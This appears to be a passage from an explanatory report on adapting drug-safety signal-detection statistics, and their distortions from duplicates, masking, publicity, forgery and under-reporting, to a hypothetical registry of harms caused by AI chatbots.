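|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | At least 3 reports, PRR of 2 or more, chi-squared of 4 or more | Passes: 40 reports, 4.0, about 75 | Fails: 1 report |
| ROR | At least 3 reports, lower bound above 1 | Passes: lower bound 2.9 | Fails: 1 report |
| IC | Lower bound above 0 | Passes: 1.2 | Fails: −2.3 |
| EBGM | EB05 above 2 | Probably passes, depending on the rest of the database | Almost certainly fails |

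That study accepted a signal only when all four methods agreed. This rule is less strict than it sounds, because all four methods use the same four numbers and their agreement is not independent confirmation. In practice, a signal is accepted if it meets the most demanding threshold.

The choice of threshold matters more than the choice of formula, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017). A threshold that is too low takes staff time away from real problems by raising false alarms, while one that is too high means real problems are found late or never. The guideline prefers using a lower bound to using the estimate itself, because this makes the test stricter when reports are few. To reduce false alarms, it recommends requiring more reports rather than a higher ratio. A product that raises a common risk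 by half may never reach a PRR of 2, however many people it harms.

Testing many pairs of products and complaints also produces false alarms. A registry with 300 products and 100 kinds of complaint has 30,000 possible pairs. Suppose 5,000 have enough reports to test and none reflects a real link. About 2.5% of those, or 125, would still have a lower bound above "no association" by chance. The PRR does not correct for this, as the FDA points out, and shrinkage mainly removes false alarms from small counts. Staff who can review 20 pairs a month need another way to choose among the remaining pairs. European agencies keep a list of medically important events and review those first. An AI registry could do the same with suicide, dangerous medical advice and threats to children.

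The result also depends on how finely the registry divides complaints. The European guideline recommends screening by preferred term, the second most detailed level in MedDRA, but treats two terms as synonyms if a person reporting a single case could not reasonably tell which one to use. By that test, "encouraged self-harm" and "failed to discourage self-harm" would often belong together, since a parent may describe the same conversation either way.

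### How well do the methods find known problems?

Researchers usually test these methods on side effects that doctors already accept. Evans and colleagues applied the PRR to the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most British reports. It flagged 481 drug-reaction pairs between 1996 and 1998. Of these, 70% were known reactions, 13% were probably due to the disease being treated, and the remaining 17%, about 80 pairs, needed further investigation. Most of the flagged pairs were therefore real reactions, but these figures don't show how many real reactions the method missed.

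*Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited* measured recall and precision for reactions that take a while to appear. Disproportionality analysis, using the ROR, had a recall of 60% to 87% and a precision of 93% to 100%. It did better with more data; in one series of tests, recall rose from 60% to 74% when the minimum number of reports per drug-reaction pair went from five to fifteen. A competing method, which looks for unusual timing between the dose and the reaction, had similar precision but found only 8% to 34% of the known reactions.

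Precision falls when true cases are rare, as with duplicates, so a registry should expect lower precision in routine use than in a test with equal numbers of real problems and harmless pairs. Suppose a method detects 70% of real problems and wrongly flags 5% of harmless pairs. In a test on 100 of each, it flags 70 real problems and 5 harmless pairs, a precision of 93%. If the registry screens 10,000 pairs, of which 100 are real problems, the same method flags 70 real problems and 495 harmless pairs, and precision drops to 12%.

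In the largest comparison, researchers from PROTECT, a European consortium, ran 15 algorithms on reports about 220 products in seven databases, four of which belonged to drug companies. No algorithm was best everywhere. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* notes that gains in recall often came with lower precision and that results depended heavily on the database. Precision also declined the longer a drug had been on the market, probably because a wider range of people took it and unrelated reports built up. A general-purpose chatbot may have this problem from its first day, because people use it for almost anything.

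For regulators, this settled a long argument about formulas. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* concludes that an agency can choose whichever measure is easiest to run and explain, then set the threshold based on how early it wants warnings and how many it can check. An AI registry has no set of accepted harms for tuning a threshold this way, so it would have to build one, for example from faults that companies have admitted and fixed, and from product-harm pairs that investigators have examined and dismissed.

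Other choices can still change the answer, such as which reports to leave out and which products to compare. In *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances*, Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) used 399 true and false drug-event pairs to test the hypothesis that the more a signal depends on the analyst's choices, the less likely it is to be real. A registry can apply this idea with little effort by running each analysis several ways and looking first at the signals that appear each time.

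Screening can be faster than waiting for a reader to notice a pattern. One of the FDA's examples is Sprint Fidelis, a wire that connected an implanted defibrillator to the heart and was prone to fracture. Ordinary methods picked up the problem in January 2007, and the manufacturer withdrew the wire that October. When analysts later mined the same database, they found that a signal had been detectable in March 2006, ten months before ordinary methods picked it up. This comparison favors data mining, because the analysts already knew what they were looking for. But the FDA also credits data mining alone with discovering, at the time rather than in hindsight, a link between one flu vaccine for the 2010–11 season and fever-related seizures in young children.

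### What a high score does not mean

A score, like a raw count, cannot show cause. The FDA writes that the association "cannot be interpreted as causal or related to risk". Assistant A could have a PRR of 4.0 because it encourages self-harm or because a charity recommends it to people in crisis.

A score also doesn't measure how often harm occurs. If every number in the table were ten times larger, the PRR would still be 4.0, though ten times as many people might have been hurt. Because the PRR uses only proportions of reports, it can be calculated without knowing how many people use the product, but it can't be used to estimate that number.

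Ranking products by their scores is the mistake readers are most likely to make. Suppose two chatbots have a million users each. One has 1,000 reports, 40 of them about self-harm, and the other has 100 reports, 10 of them about self-harm. The second has a higher share of self-harm reports, 10% against 4%, and so a higher PRR, even though it has a quarter as many self-harm reports for the same number of users. Its share is higher because it has only 90 reports about other problems, while the first has 960. A product that doubled the risk of every kind of harm would have a PRR of 1 for each kind, because their shares of its reports would be normal.

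The European Medicines Agency cites research in which disproportionality scores correlated with the relative risks found in epidemiological studies. This is compatible with the FDA's warning, because larger scores tend to go with larger risks across many drugs, but the score for any one drug-event pair may be badly off. The European agency uses the correlation only to argue against high thresholds, since a modest score can reflect a real but modest risk.

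Many published studies ignore these limits. Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024), in *The Reporting of a Disproportionality Analysis for Drug Safety Signal Detection*, cite reviews in which over 75% of disproportionality studies left out details a reader would need to understand or repeat the analysis. More than two thirds of authors overstated or misread their results, especially in the abstract. To address these problems, the paper presents READUS-PV, a reporting guideline that 34 experts from universities, industry and regulators drew up. It has 32 recommendations under 14 headings, plus 12 for abstracts. Under the guideline, authors should name the database and the date of extraction, justify how they grouped drugs and events, state the threshold, give confidence intervals, and describe any reading of individual cases. They should also state that the analysis alone cannot prove causation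 or measure how often an event occurs.

Most of this applies unchanged to an analysis of AI complaints. The item on grouping needs the most thought, because a reader of the Assistant A result would need to know whether "Assistant A" includes every version, the free and paid tiers, and other companies' apps that run on the same model.

Many weak papers have appeared despite the guideline. These studies take very little work to produce. pvda screened more than four million rows of US vaccine data in under ten seconds on an ordinary laptop. An author can choose any of thousands of drugs, run the program, and have a language model write up whatever crosses the threshold.

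GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026) describes a study in which Spick and colleagues used trends from before 2023 to forecast how many papers would draw on 36 health datasets, then compared the forecast with actual publications up to 2025. Nine datasets, including FAERS, showed signs of exploitation by paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of mass-produced papers. Together the nine had 23,005 publications in 2025, about 11,600 more than forecast. The method can detect an excess but can't identify which papers are worthless, and some of the growth may be honest work that AI tools made easier. Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025) reports that one journal responded by refusing papers based on such databases.

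An AI registry that publishes its data should expect the same treatment, and it has the further problem that competitors can commission an analysis as easily as academics can. Closing the data would also shut out the outsiders most likely to catch the registry's errors. The registry would do better to publish its own screening results with a note on what staff found when they read the cases. A journalist who receives a paper about Assistant A's PRR could then check whether anyone has read the cases behind the number.

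### When one product has most of the reports

Reports in a drug database are spread across thousands of products, and the comparison relies on that variety. The European Medicines Agency assumes that the background contains a diverse mix of medicines, most of which have no link to the event. A registry of AI harm may be much less diverse, because a few companies supply most of the chatbots that people use.

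Suppose one model accounts for 80% of all reports. If the model has no link to an event, we would expect it to account for 80% of that event's reports too. Even if every report of the event concerns this model, its ratio of observed to expected reports is only 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. In general, the ratio cannot exceed one divided by the product's share of the database.

The ceiling makes some of the usual thresholds useless. A product with half of the reports or more cannot have a raw ratio above 2, so it has practically no chance of an EB05 above 2. It can still meet the IC's threshold, but that takes far more evidence. Three reports may be enough for a small app, while the model with 80% of the database would need 107 reports of an event that nobody had reported for any other product.

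The PRR has no such ceiling, because it leaves the product's own reports out of the comparison group. In a hypothetical registry of 20,000 reports, the dominant model has 16,000, of which 220 concern self-harm, and all other products together have 4,000, of which 10 concern self-harm.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | (220 / 16,000) / (10 / 4,000) | 5.5 |
| Observed / expected | 220 / (16,000 × 230 / 20,000) = 220 / 184 | 1.2 |
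| IC | log₂(220.5 / 184.5) | 0.26 (lower bound 0.03) |

The PRR suggests a serious problem, while the IC barely passes. A registry with a dominant product should therefore calculate the PRR or the ROR as well. But the figure of 5.5 rests on only ten reports about other products. With five, it would have been 11, and with none, the formula would have divided by zero. The other products may also be a poor comparison. If most of them write code or edit photos, self-harm would rarely come up in their reports, and almost any general chatbot would look dangerous by comparison.

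Staff can get round this problem by comparing the dominant model's new version with its previous one. If the previous version has 12,000 reports, 120 of them about self-harm, and the new version has 4,000 with 100, the shares are 1% and 2.5%. The new version has a PRR of 2.5 against the old one, and other companies' products don't affect the result. This is a good way to find out whether an update made things worse, but it cannot detect a fault present in every version, because all the shares would be equally high. The two versions may also have different users, for example if the company gives the new one to paying customers first. The method works only if staff can tell which version each report concerns.

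Registries can also compare a product with others that people use for the same purpose. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* tried this in a pilot study of four drugs in EudraVigilance, calculating PRRs against medicines from the same therapeutic area instead of the whole database. Drugs for the same disease go to similar patients, so the disease's own symptoms should no longer stand out.

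If Assistant A from the earlier example is a companion app, the registry could compare it with only other companion apps. Suppose those apps account for 2,000 of the other products' 19,000 reports and 80 of their 190 self-harm complaints. Self-harm complaints then make up 4% of the companion apps' reports, the same share as for Assistant A, and Assistant A's PRR falls from 4.0 to 1.0. That may mean that lonely and distressed people choose companion apps, and that Assistant A is no worse for them than its rivals. It may equally mean that all companion apps encourage self-harm. A registry that made only the narrower comparison would miss this second possibility, so it should report both PRRs.

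Splitting the data by user or place follows the same logic. The European Medicines Agency found that separate analyses of subgroups consistently worked better than stratification, which adjusts for the subgroups but combines them into one overall result. Age and country were the most promising ways to divide drug reports. For a chatbot, analyzing teenagers' reports alone could reveal a problem that adults' reports would otherwise obscure. However, the benefits appeared in large international databases and may not extend to small ones. If the 40 self-harm reports about Assistant A came from ten countries, most countries would have too few reports to test.

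The last option is to follow one product over time. Most drug screening assumes that a medicine's risks stay constant, but the European guideline lists exceptions that resemble a change to an AI model, such as a manufacturing fault or a new way of using the product. The simplest check compares the latest month's reports about a product with those from earlier months. It needs no data on other products, so it works even when one product dominates the reports, but a growing audience or a burst of publicity can trigger it as readily as a new danger.

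Tracking the share of one kind of complaint avoids some of that, since growth in use should raise all kinds together. The analyst must then choose between using all reports to date and only recent ones. If Assistant A receives 50 new reports next month and 10 concern self-harm, its cumulative share rises only from 4.0% to 4.8%, but the share among the new reports is 20%. The cumulative share moves more slowly the longer a product's history, so a registry that wants to catch a bad update should look at recent reports separately. Ten reports are still few, though, and checking every month creates more chances of a false alarm. The European Medicines Agency also warns that researchers have done little to test the performance of methods based on changes over time, and recommends that agencies adopting them check it continuously.

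## How does a flood of reports distort these statistics?

The PRR changes when a flood adds to only one of the four counts used to calculate it. The table shows the effects of four changes, each made separately to the original invented registry, in which Assistant A had a PRR of 4.0 for self-harm complaints.

| Change | Self-harm share, Assistant A | Self-harm share, other products | A's PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
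| None | 40 / 1,000 = 4% | 190 / 19,000 = 1% | 4.0 |
| A's 40 reports describe 10 events, and staff remove 30 duplicates | 10 / 970 = 1.03% | 1% | 1.03 |
| 1,000 junk reports about A arrive, none on self-harm | 40 / 2,000 = 2% | 1% | 2.0 |
| 5,000 self-harm reports about Assistant B arrive | 4% | 5,190 / 24,000 = 21.6% | 0.18 |
| 19,000 reports on other matters arrive about other products | 4% | 190 / 38,000 = 0.5% | 8.0 |

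In the duplicates example, repeated reports produced the whole signal, and A is no worse than average. The junk reports leave A exactly on the usual PRR threshold of 2, and one more junk report would take it below. The IC does slightly better here, since its lower bound falls from 1.2 to 0.3 but stays above zero. The reports about Assistant B distort the statistics most. They make A seem to have less than a fifth of the normal share of self-harm complaints, although nothing about A has changed.

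The size of a flood alone does not cause these errors. Junk reports waste staff time but don't change the scores if they are spread across products in proportion to existing reports. For example, if 1,000 junk reports about A and 19,000 about other products arrived together, the shares would fall to 2% and 0.5%, but the PRR would still be 4.0.

### How one product hides another's problem

The third disturbance is masking, in which a mass of reports about one product hides another's signal. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in VigiBase involving venlafaxine, an antidepressant, and rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle. Statins, which lower cholesterol, are a known cause of rhabdomyolysis and account for 43% of all reports of it. By 2003, VigiBase held 15 reports of rhabdomyolysis with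 venlafaxine, fewer than the 23 expected. Removing the statin reports of rhabdomyolysis left 14, more than the 6 then expected. The signal was therefore detectable in 2003, but it did not appear in the full data until 2010.

Analysts measure this effect with the masking ratio, which is the PRR after removing reports about the product suspected of causing it, divided by the PRR before. For Assistant A, removing the 5,000 reports about B raises the PRR from 0.18 to 4.0, a masking ratio of about 22.

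Removing the largest sources of reports may not be enough. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, a 2026 study of FAERS reports on bone death, used 34 negative controls, drugs with no known link to the condition. Their RORs should have been around 1, but the median was 0.16. Removing 383,790 reports that named certain bone drugs or HIV drugs involved in lawsuits, which accounted for 58% of the cases, raised the median only to 0.38. Removing the reports about steroids as well raised it only to 0.44, because many smaller sources together were still hiding signals.

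This was an extreme case. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* cites a general finding that serious masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects rarely reported events. AI registries are probably more vulnerable to masking, because they cover fewer products and many kinds of complaint will be rare. AI registries could also use negative controls, but a photo editor would be a poor control for self-harm, since hardly anyone discusses a crisis with one. A better control would be a general chatbot whose self-harm complaints staff have already investigated and dismissed.

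### The COVID-19 vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccination campaigns created a natural experiment in masking, because some databases received a flood of reports about a few new products and others did not. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that COVID-19 vaccines account for 57.8% of reports in VAERS and 13.9% in VigiBase, but only 0.3% in FAERS, because American vaccine reports go to VAERS instead.

In *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on the spontaneous reporting and signal detection*, Montes-Grajales, Garcia-Serna and Mestres (2023) calculated PRRs for VigiBase, FAERS and the Japanese database JADER using reports up to the end of 2021, then repeated the calculation without reports that named only COVID-19 vaccines. For the 25 events that had increased most, the full data produced 32.4% fewer signals than the data without those reports. The reduction averaged 40% in VigiBase, and there was none in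 FAERS.

Headache, for example, appeared in about 4% of reports in earlier years and in almost 15% in 2021. Including the vaccine reports reduced the number of drugs with a signal for headache from 387 to 221. The average masking ratio for headache was only 1.3, so many of the lost signals had probably been just above the threshold.

Most events did not show this effect. Across all 919 events in the study, the median number of signals was 11.3% higher than before the pandemic when the vaccine reports were included and 7.7% higher when they were excluded. The slightly higher figure is consistent with background dilution, shown in the last row of the table above. Reports on unrelated matters lower the event's share of reports for all other products, which raises the score of the product being tested.

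Montes-Grajales and colleagues recommend removing vaccine-only reports before any disproportionality analysis. Removing them brought the number of signals for the 25 events to 7.1% above the pre-pandemic level, but only about three quarters of the drug-event pairs were the same as before the pandemic. A normal total therefore does not prove that the correction recovered every lost signal, although some of the differences may reflect two more years of reports on other drugs.

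Excluding reports also has drawbacks. Panajotovikj and Mestres left out every report that mentioned a COVID-19 vaccine, even if it named other drugs too. This removed about 5.5 million reports from VigiBase and more than half of those in VAERS. The remaining VAERS reports are much older. Without the COVID-19 vaccine reports, the period covering the most recent 70% of VAERS reports grows from seven years to seventeen.

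An analysis that leaves out the vaccines also cannot find problems with them, so someone has to examine those reports separately. *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines* did this with about 4.2 million reports from EudraVigilance, using 47 other products for comparison. For 2023, it found a PRR of 5.4 for a group of nerve disorders reported with one vaccine, Jcovden. An AI registry that set aside 5,000 complaints about Assistant B to get a clearer view of Assistant A would likewise need to investigate B, since the complaints might be true.

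### Warnings and lawsuits

Publicity from warnings, news or lawsuits can cause a flood of reports even when a product is doing no more harm than before. Drug safety researchers have looked for this effect, called stimulated reporting, many times, with mixed results.

Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulated Reporting*, examined FDA alerts on 100 drugs. For 43 of the drugs, they could compare the real alert with a sham one, set at an arbitrary date five quarters earlier. Reports rose after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham ones, and rises of 50% or more followed seven of each. The comparison may understate the effect of alerts, because the sham dates fell earlier in each drug's life, when its use may have been growing faster. Several of the researchers worked for AdverseEvents, which sold analyses of FAERS data. The paper cites earlier studies that did find an effect,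 including one in which FDA researchers found a large increase in rhabdomyolysis reports for statins after an alert about one statin.

The European study *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?* (Segec, Slattery and colleagues, 2020) followed 11 substances that regulators had added to a public list of medicines under extra scrutiny. Reports rose gradually afterwards, again with no sudden jump.

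Tippett and Chen (2020), in *Does Attorney Advertising Stimulate Adverse Event Reporting?*, tested whether lawyers' television advertisements prompt reports. They matched 412,901 FAERS reports with 53,765 broadcasts over one year and found no significant link. Reports were about 19% higher in the week after an FDA safety action and 9% higher in the week after media coverage. Lawyers filed 6% of the reports overall and 0.6% for the median drug, but 68% for testosterone. Those reports came in bursts many weeks after the advertising peaked.

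Lawsuits thus have a small effect on average, but they generate very large numbers of reports for a few products. *Alleged isotretinoin-associated inflammatory bowel disease* (2013) found that lawyers had filed 1,944 of the 2,214 FAERS reports linking the acne drug isotretinoin to bowel disease, and estimated that this inflated the signal 5.8-fold. Most of the signal therefore came from litigation, though the drug may still cause the disease.

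Reports from lawsuits can hide signals as well as inflate them. *FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals* (Brennan, 2019) describes an analysis of FAERS with and without reports linked to litigation. Of 209,198 signals, 90% appeared whether or not those reports were included. About 6% appeared only when the lawsuit reports were included, and about 4% (some 8,400) appeared only when they were excluded. Many of the signals in this last group concerned kidney disease. For the stomach drug metoclopramide, 65% of nearly 28,000 reports came from litigation, so its scores depended heavily on whether analysts included them.

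### Rumours and new products

Notoriety bias arises when people are more likely to notice and report an event because they have heard that a product causes it. Until 1998, VigiBase held only one report of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Fusaroli and colleagues write that in 1999 there were 42, against 0.4 expected. A fraudulent paper, since retracted, had claimed a link, and the publicity also raised autism scores for other vaccines. The statistics correctly detected a change in reporting, but the vaccine had not caused the reported autism.

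A news story about Assistant A and self-harm could have the same effect. Parents might search old conversations and blame A for a crisis that began before their child used it. Others might find a real case they would not otherwise have reported. Discarding every complaint that followed the story would remove the real cases along with the mistaken ones. Staff can instead compare when the events happened with when people reported them. If most of the events happened before the story, the story may have uncovered old harm, and the rise in reports does not mean that A has recently become more dangerous.

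Publicity about one product may also reduce reports about others. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions*, a German study of ADHD drugs, suggests that reports about these drugs fell between 2021 and 2022 because people were reporting vaccine reactions instead, but it did not test this explanation.

New products may attract more reports simply because they are new. Under the Weber effect, reports about a drug climb for about two years after launch and then fall, even if the drug is no safer. Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014), in *The Weber Effect*, looked for this pattern in FAERS reports on 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010. They concluded that it did not hold, according to Fierce Pharma's *Contrary to popular belief, side-effect reports on new meds keep a steady pace*. *Diverging Safety Signals* found the pattern in European reports for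 only one of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease.

An AI registry therefore can't treat the Weber effect as a rule and correct for it. The effect also changes report counts more than the PRR, which would change only if early users complained about different things than later users. That could easily happen with a new AI model, since its first users may be programmers testing it and its later users may include teenagers.

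### Which corrections work on an honest flood?

When one product dominates the reports of an event, the simplest remedy is to leave it out of the comparison. But narrowing the comparison group can make masking worse. Fusaroli and colleagues found 70 reports of anaemia with tisagenlecleucel, a leukaemia treatment, against 23 expected from the whole database. Since leukaemia itself causes anaemia, they then compared only reports about leukaemia patients, and the signal disappeared, with 33 reports against 36 expected. Many of those patients took other drugs linked to anaemia, and these drugs dominated the smaller group.

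The same would happen to Assistant A if A and B were both companion apps. Before the flood, A's PRR against other companion apps was 1.0. B's 5,000 reports bring the total for those other apps to 7,000, of which 5,080 concern self-harm, and A's PRR falls to 0.06. Before narrowing a comparison, staff should check which products account for most of the reports in the narrower group.

Analysing each type of reporter separately works well for reports prompted by lawsuits, since FAERS records which reports came from lawyers. It could also have helped with the COVID-19 vaccines. In EudraVigilance, people other than health professionals sent 57.3% of the COVID-19 vaccine reports in 2021 but only 33% of those about comparison products. If patients report headaches more readily than doctors do, a comparison that combines their reports will partly reflect the different mix of reporters.

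Separating the data by period limits the damage from a short flood. If all 5,000 complaints about B arrived in June, the scores for the months through May would still be valid, though a fault that appeared in A during June could go unnoticed.

A registry could also cap how many reports from one source count toward a score. Suppose ten accounts had sent the 5,000 reports about B. With a cap of five per account, only 50 would count, and A's PRR would be 3.2 instead of 0.18. But if one charity had filed all 40 self-harm complaints about A on behalf of different families, the same cap would count only five of them and cut A's PRR to 0.5. This cap therefore needs the same exemption for checked organisations as a cap on submissions. It should also affect only the score, so that people can still read all 40 complaints.

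The most informative correction is to calculate scores with and without a suspect batch, as the FDA officials did. Analysts can sometimes find such a batch even when its reports are not labelled. Fusaroli and colleagues found 886 reports linking the cancer drug docetaxel to anhedonia, an inability to feel pleasure, against 101 expected. Of these, 95% listed the same seven complaints, including hair loss, anxiety and pain. Only six other reports in VigiBase had that combination, and the researchers thought a single court case had probably produced the cluster. Without the cluster, there were 67 reports of anhedonia with docetaxel, against 97 expected.

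### What if someone floods the registry on purpose?

These floods came from vaccination campaigns, publicity and lawsuits, and the people behind them mostly had no reason to hide where their reports came from. Someone forging reports to smear a rival does have a reason, and needs very few reports. Suppose the rival's product has 1,000 reports, 10 of them about self-harm, the same 1% share as other products. Adding eleven false self-harm complaints raises its PRR for self-harm to 2.1, and it also passes the usual thresholds for chi-squared and the IC.

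Hiding a fault takes more work. To bring its PRR below 2, A's maker could submit 1,001 trivial complaints about its own product, or only 194 false self-harm complaints about competitors, which would also smear them. If all 194 named a product that previously had 20 self-harm complaints among 2,000 reports, that product's PRR would rise from about 0.9 to 8.4.

The table shows how each correction would fare.

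| Correction | Against a smear | Against hiding a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the dominant product | Does not help, since the false reports name the target | Fails if the forger spreads them over many products |
| Separate reporter types | Fails if the forger lies about being a patient | Fails for the same reason |
| Separate periods | Fails if the reports arrive slowly | Fails for the same reason |
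| Count at most five reports per account | The forger needs 3 accounts | The forger needs 39 accounts |
| Remove a suspect batch | Works if the forger leaves a pattern | Works if the forger leaves a pattern, but may remove real complaints |

None of these corrections reliably stops a careful forger, though caps and batch checks make forgery harder. A separate score based only on reports the provider has confirmed would exclude most smears, but a company hiding its own fault could refuse to confirm genuine complaints.

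Raw counts offer some protection against hiding, because a forger can add reports but cannot delete them. All 40 self-harm complaints about Assistant A remain in the registry however low its PRR falls. If the registry flagged for staff any product with, say, ten new self-harm complaints, whatever its score, it would still flag Assistant A. It would also flag the smeared rival with its eleven false complaints, so staff must read the cases before the registry publishes a warning.

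A forger can still distort a count by exploiting the registry's clean-up. A's maker could submit 400 crude imitations of the 40 genuine complaints, with the same phrases and dates. If staff deleted everything that resembled the imitations, they would delete the genuine complaints too, and A's PRR would fall to zero. Staff should set suspect reports aside instead of deleting them, and check the earliest ones individually, since the genuine complaints would have arrived before the copies.

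## How much harm is never reported?

A registry can receive far more reports than its staff can read and still miss most of the harm. Suppose AI products harm 1,000 people in a month. Sixty of them report it, and forgers send another 5,000 reports. The registry then holds 5,060 reports but has no record of the other 940 people harmed. Statistical corrections can reduce the distortion from forged reports, but they can't recover reports that nobody sent.

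The best estimates of how much harm goes unreported come from drug safety. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for side effects and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%.

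That range is wider than it looks, because it means people reported between 2% and 18% of reactions. Forty reports could represent about 2,000 events at a 2% reporting rate, or 220 at 18%. A registry therefore can't estimate the true total by multiplying its count by a standard factor.

Doctors report serious reactions somewhat more often, but not reliably. In five studies of general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, it was 95% even for serious reactions. Reporting rates also vary widely from place to place. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, the Canadian reporting programme received reports of only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. One Australian centre reported 71.6% of its severe skin reactions.

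Hazell and Shakir's review is twenty years old, and patients report far more now than they did then. But *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) still cites an estimate that only 6–10% of reactions are reported. There is no comparable set of studies on AI harm.

### Why people stay silent

*Why Clinicians Don't Report Adverse Drug Events* (2018) draws on 238 hours of observing clinicians at work. The clinicians investigated 65 suspected adverse drug events and recorded them in patients' charts, but reported none to an outside agency. They were short of time, and reporting would have meant writing everything down twice.

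In 1976 the British drug safety specialist William Inman proposed a list, known as the "seven deadly sins", of reasons why doctors don't report. He later revised it, and reviews give slightly different versions. García-Abeijon and colleagues used an expanded list to sort the findings of 65 studies of health professionals. The table shows the main reasons, with a possible AI equivalent for each.

| Reason | What it means | Studies that found it (of 65) | Possible AI equivalent |
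|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Not recognising a reaction, or not knowing what to report or where | 56 | Not knowing that a registry exists |
| Lethargy | Lack of time or interest, or forgetting | 55 | Giving up halfway through a long form |
| Complacency | Believing that only safe drugs reach the market | 30 | Assuming that the company tested for this |
| Diffidence | Fear of looking foolish over a mere suspicion | 29 | Embarrassment at having trusted a chatbot |
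| Insecurity (a later addition) | Believing that nobody can be sure of the cause | 22 | Not knowing whether the chatbot made a crisis worse |
| Legal fears | Fear of involvement in a lawsuit | 19 | A clinic fearing liability for a tool it chose |
| Indifference | Believing that one case adds nothing | 18 | "Everyone knows chatbots make mistakes" |

The counts show how many studies found each reason, not how many people gave it. In the studies that found ignorance, an average of 38% of respondents cited it. In those that found lethargy, the average was 33%.

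Patients have similar reasons for not reporting. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, found only 13 studies, ten of which identified ignorance as a cause. Ignorance affected between 11% and 73% of patients, depending on the study, and lethargy between 4% and 17%. Some patients thought that reporting was their doctor's job, and others didn't bother once the reaction had passed. For a public registry of AI harm, these figures suggest that telling people it exists may matter more than shortening the form. A link inside the chatbot would tell users about the registry and make reporting easier.

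Victims of AI harm may also fail to report it because they don't know that AI was involved. A patient usually knows which tablets she took, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that software ranked the applications, and improving the reporting form won't change that.

### Can a registry persuade more people to report?

Cervantes-Arellano, Castelán-Martínez and colleagues (2024), in *Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance*, reviewed 11 randomised trials of ways to teach health professionals about reporting. In the five trials whose results they could combine, training raised the odds of a report 4.7-fold (95% interval 2.5 to 9.1), though the effects varied widely. The largest effect was in a 2006 Portuguese trial, where workshops, reminder cards and report forms raised reporting about tenfold.

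*Workshop- and Telephone-Based Interventions to Improve Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting* (Herdeiro, Ribeiro-Vaz and colleagues, 2012) compared workshops and phone calls as ways to increase reporting among 6,579 doctors in northern Portugal. Doctors at the workshop practised filling in the reporting form for a real case. Over the next 20 months, the workshop group sent four times as many reports as the control group, and nearly seven times as many about serious reactions. Phone calls increased reporting only for the first four months. Only 200 of the 1,472 doctors assigned to a workshop or a call took part, and the analysis included those who didn't, so the effect on participants was probably larger.

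Staff at a registry that already has too many reports may hesitate to invite more, but good training can bring in a larger share of the serious reports they most want.

The effects fade. Cervantes-Arellano and colleagues found that workshops raised the odds of reporting 17-fold at four months, 4-fold at eight months and 3-fold at sixteen. *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting* (Potlog Shchory, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of a five-month campaign of lectures, posters, text messages and ward visits at one Israeli medical centre. Reports rose sharply, then fell almost to their starting level during the nine months of follow-up.

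The same trial suggests that convenience matters. The campaign hospital had reporting binders on its wards, and 285 of its 288 reports came through them. The other three came through the health ministry's website, the only channel the trial counted at the two comparison hospitals. The binders may account for some of the campaign's apparent effect.

*Educational Interventions Improve Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting* (Chiang, Rode and Sarkar, 2025) summarises five studies in which education combined with report forms and reminder cards tripled reporting. Even a lasting threefold increase would raise a 6% reporting rate to only 18%. The studies involved health professionals, who see many cases and can form a habit of reporting, whereas someone harmed by a chatbot may have only one event to report in a lifetime.

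A successful reporting campaign causes stimulated reporting, and when reports fall as its effect fades, the product will seem to have become safer. A registry should therefore publish the dates of its campaigns alongside its data.

### Estimating what is missing

The most direct way to measure under-reporting is to compare the registry with a source that captures nearly every event. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared spontaneous reports about two eye medicines with a study that actively looked for side effects. The researchers, who work for the medicines' manufacturer, put both on the same scale by counting reactions per 10,000 daily doses. For example, if the active study found 50 reactions per 10,000 doses and the reporting system had received 2, 96% of reactions would have gone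 unreported.

A hospital could do something similar for AI. For three months, staff could ask every patient admitted with a medication overdose whether a chatbot had advised them, then check how many of the cases involving a chatbot had reached the registry. This would measure under-reporting only for harm severe enough to need hospital admission.

When no source is complete, capture-recapture can estimate the total from two incomplete ones. Ecologists use it to count animals: they catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one registry lists 60 events and another lists 50, with 10 events on both lists. The first registry therefore found 10 of the second's 50 events, or 20%. If it found 20% of all events, its 60 events imply a total of 300:

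Total = 60 × 50 / 10 = 300

The two lists together contain 100 different events, so about 200 of the estimated 300 are missing from both. The estimated total is rough because it depends heavily on the overlap. It would be 500 with 6 shared events and 200 with 15. Matching errors also change the estimate. If staff recognised only 5 of the 10 shared events, they would estimate a total of 600.

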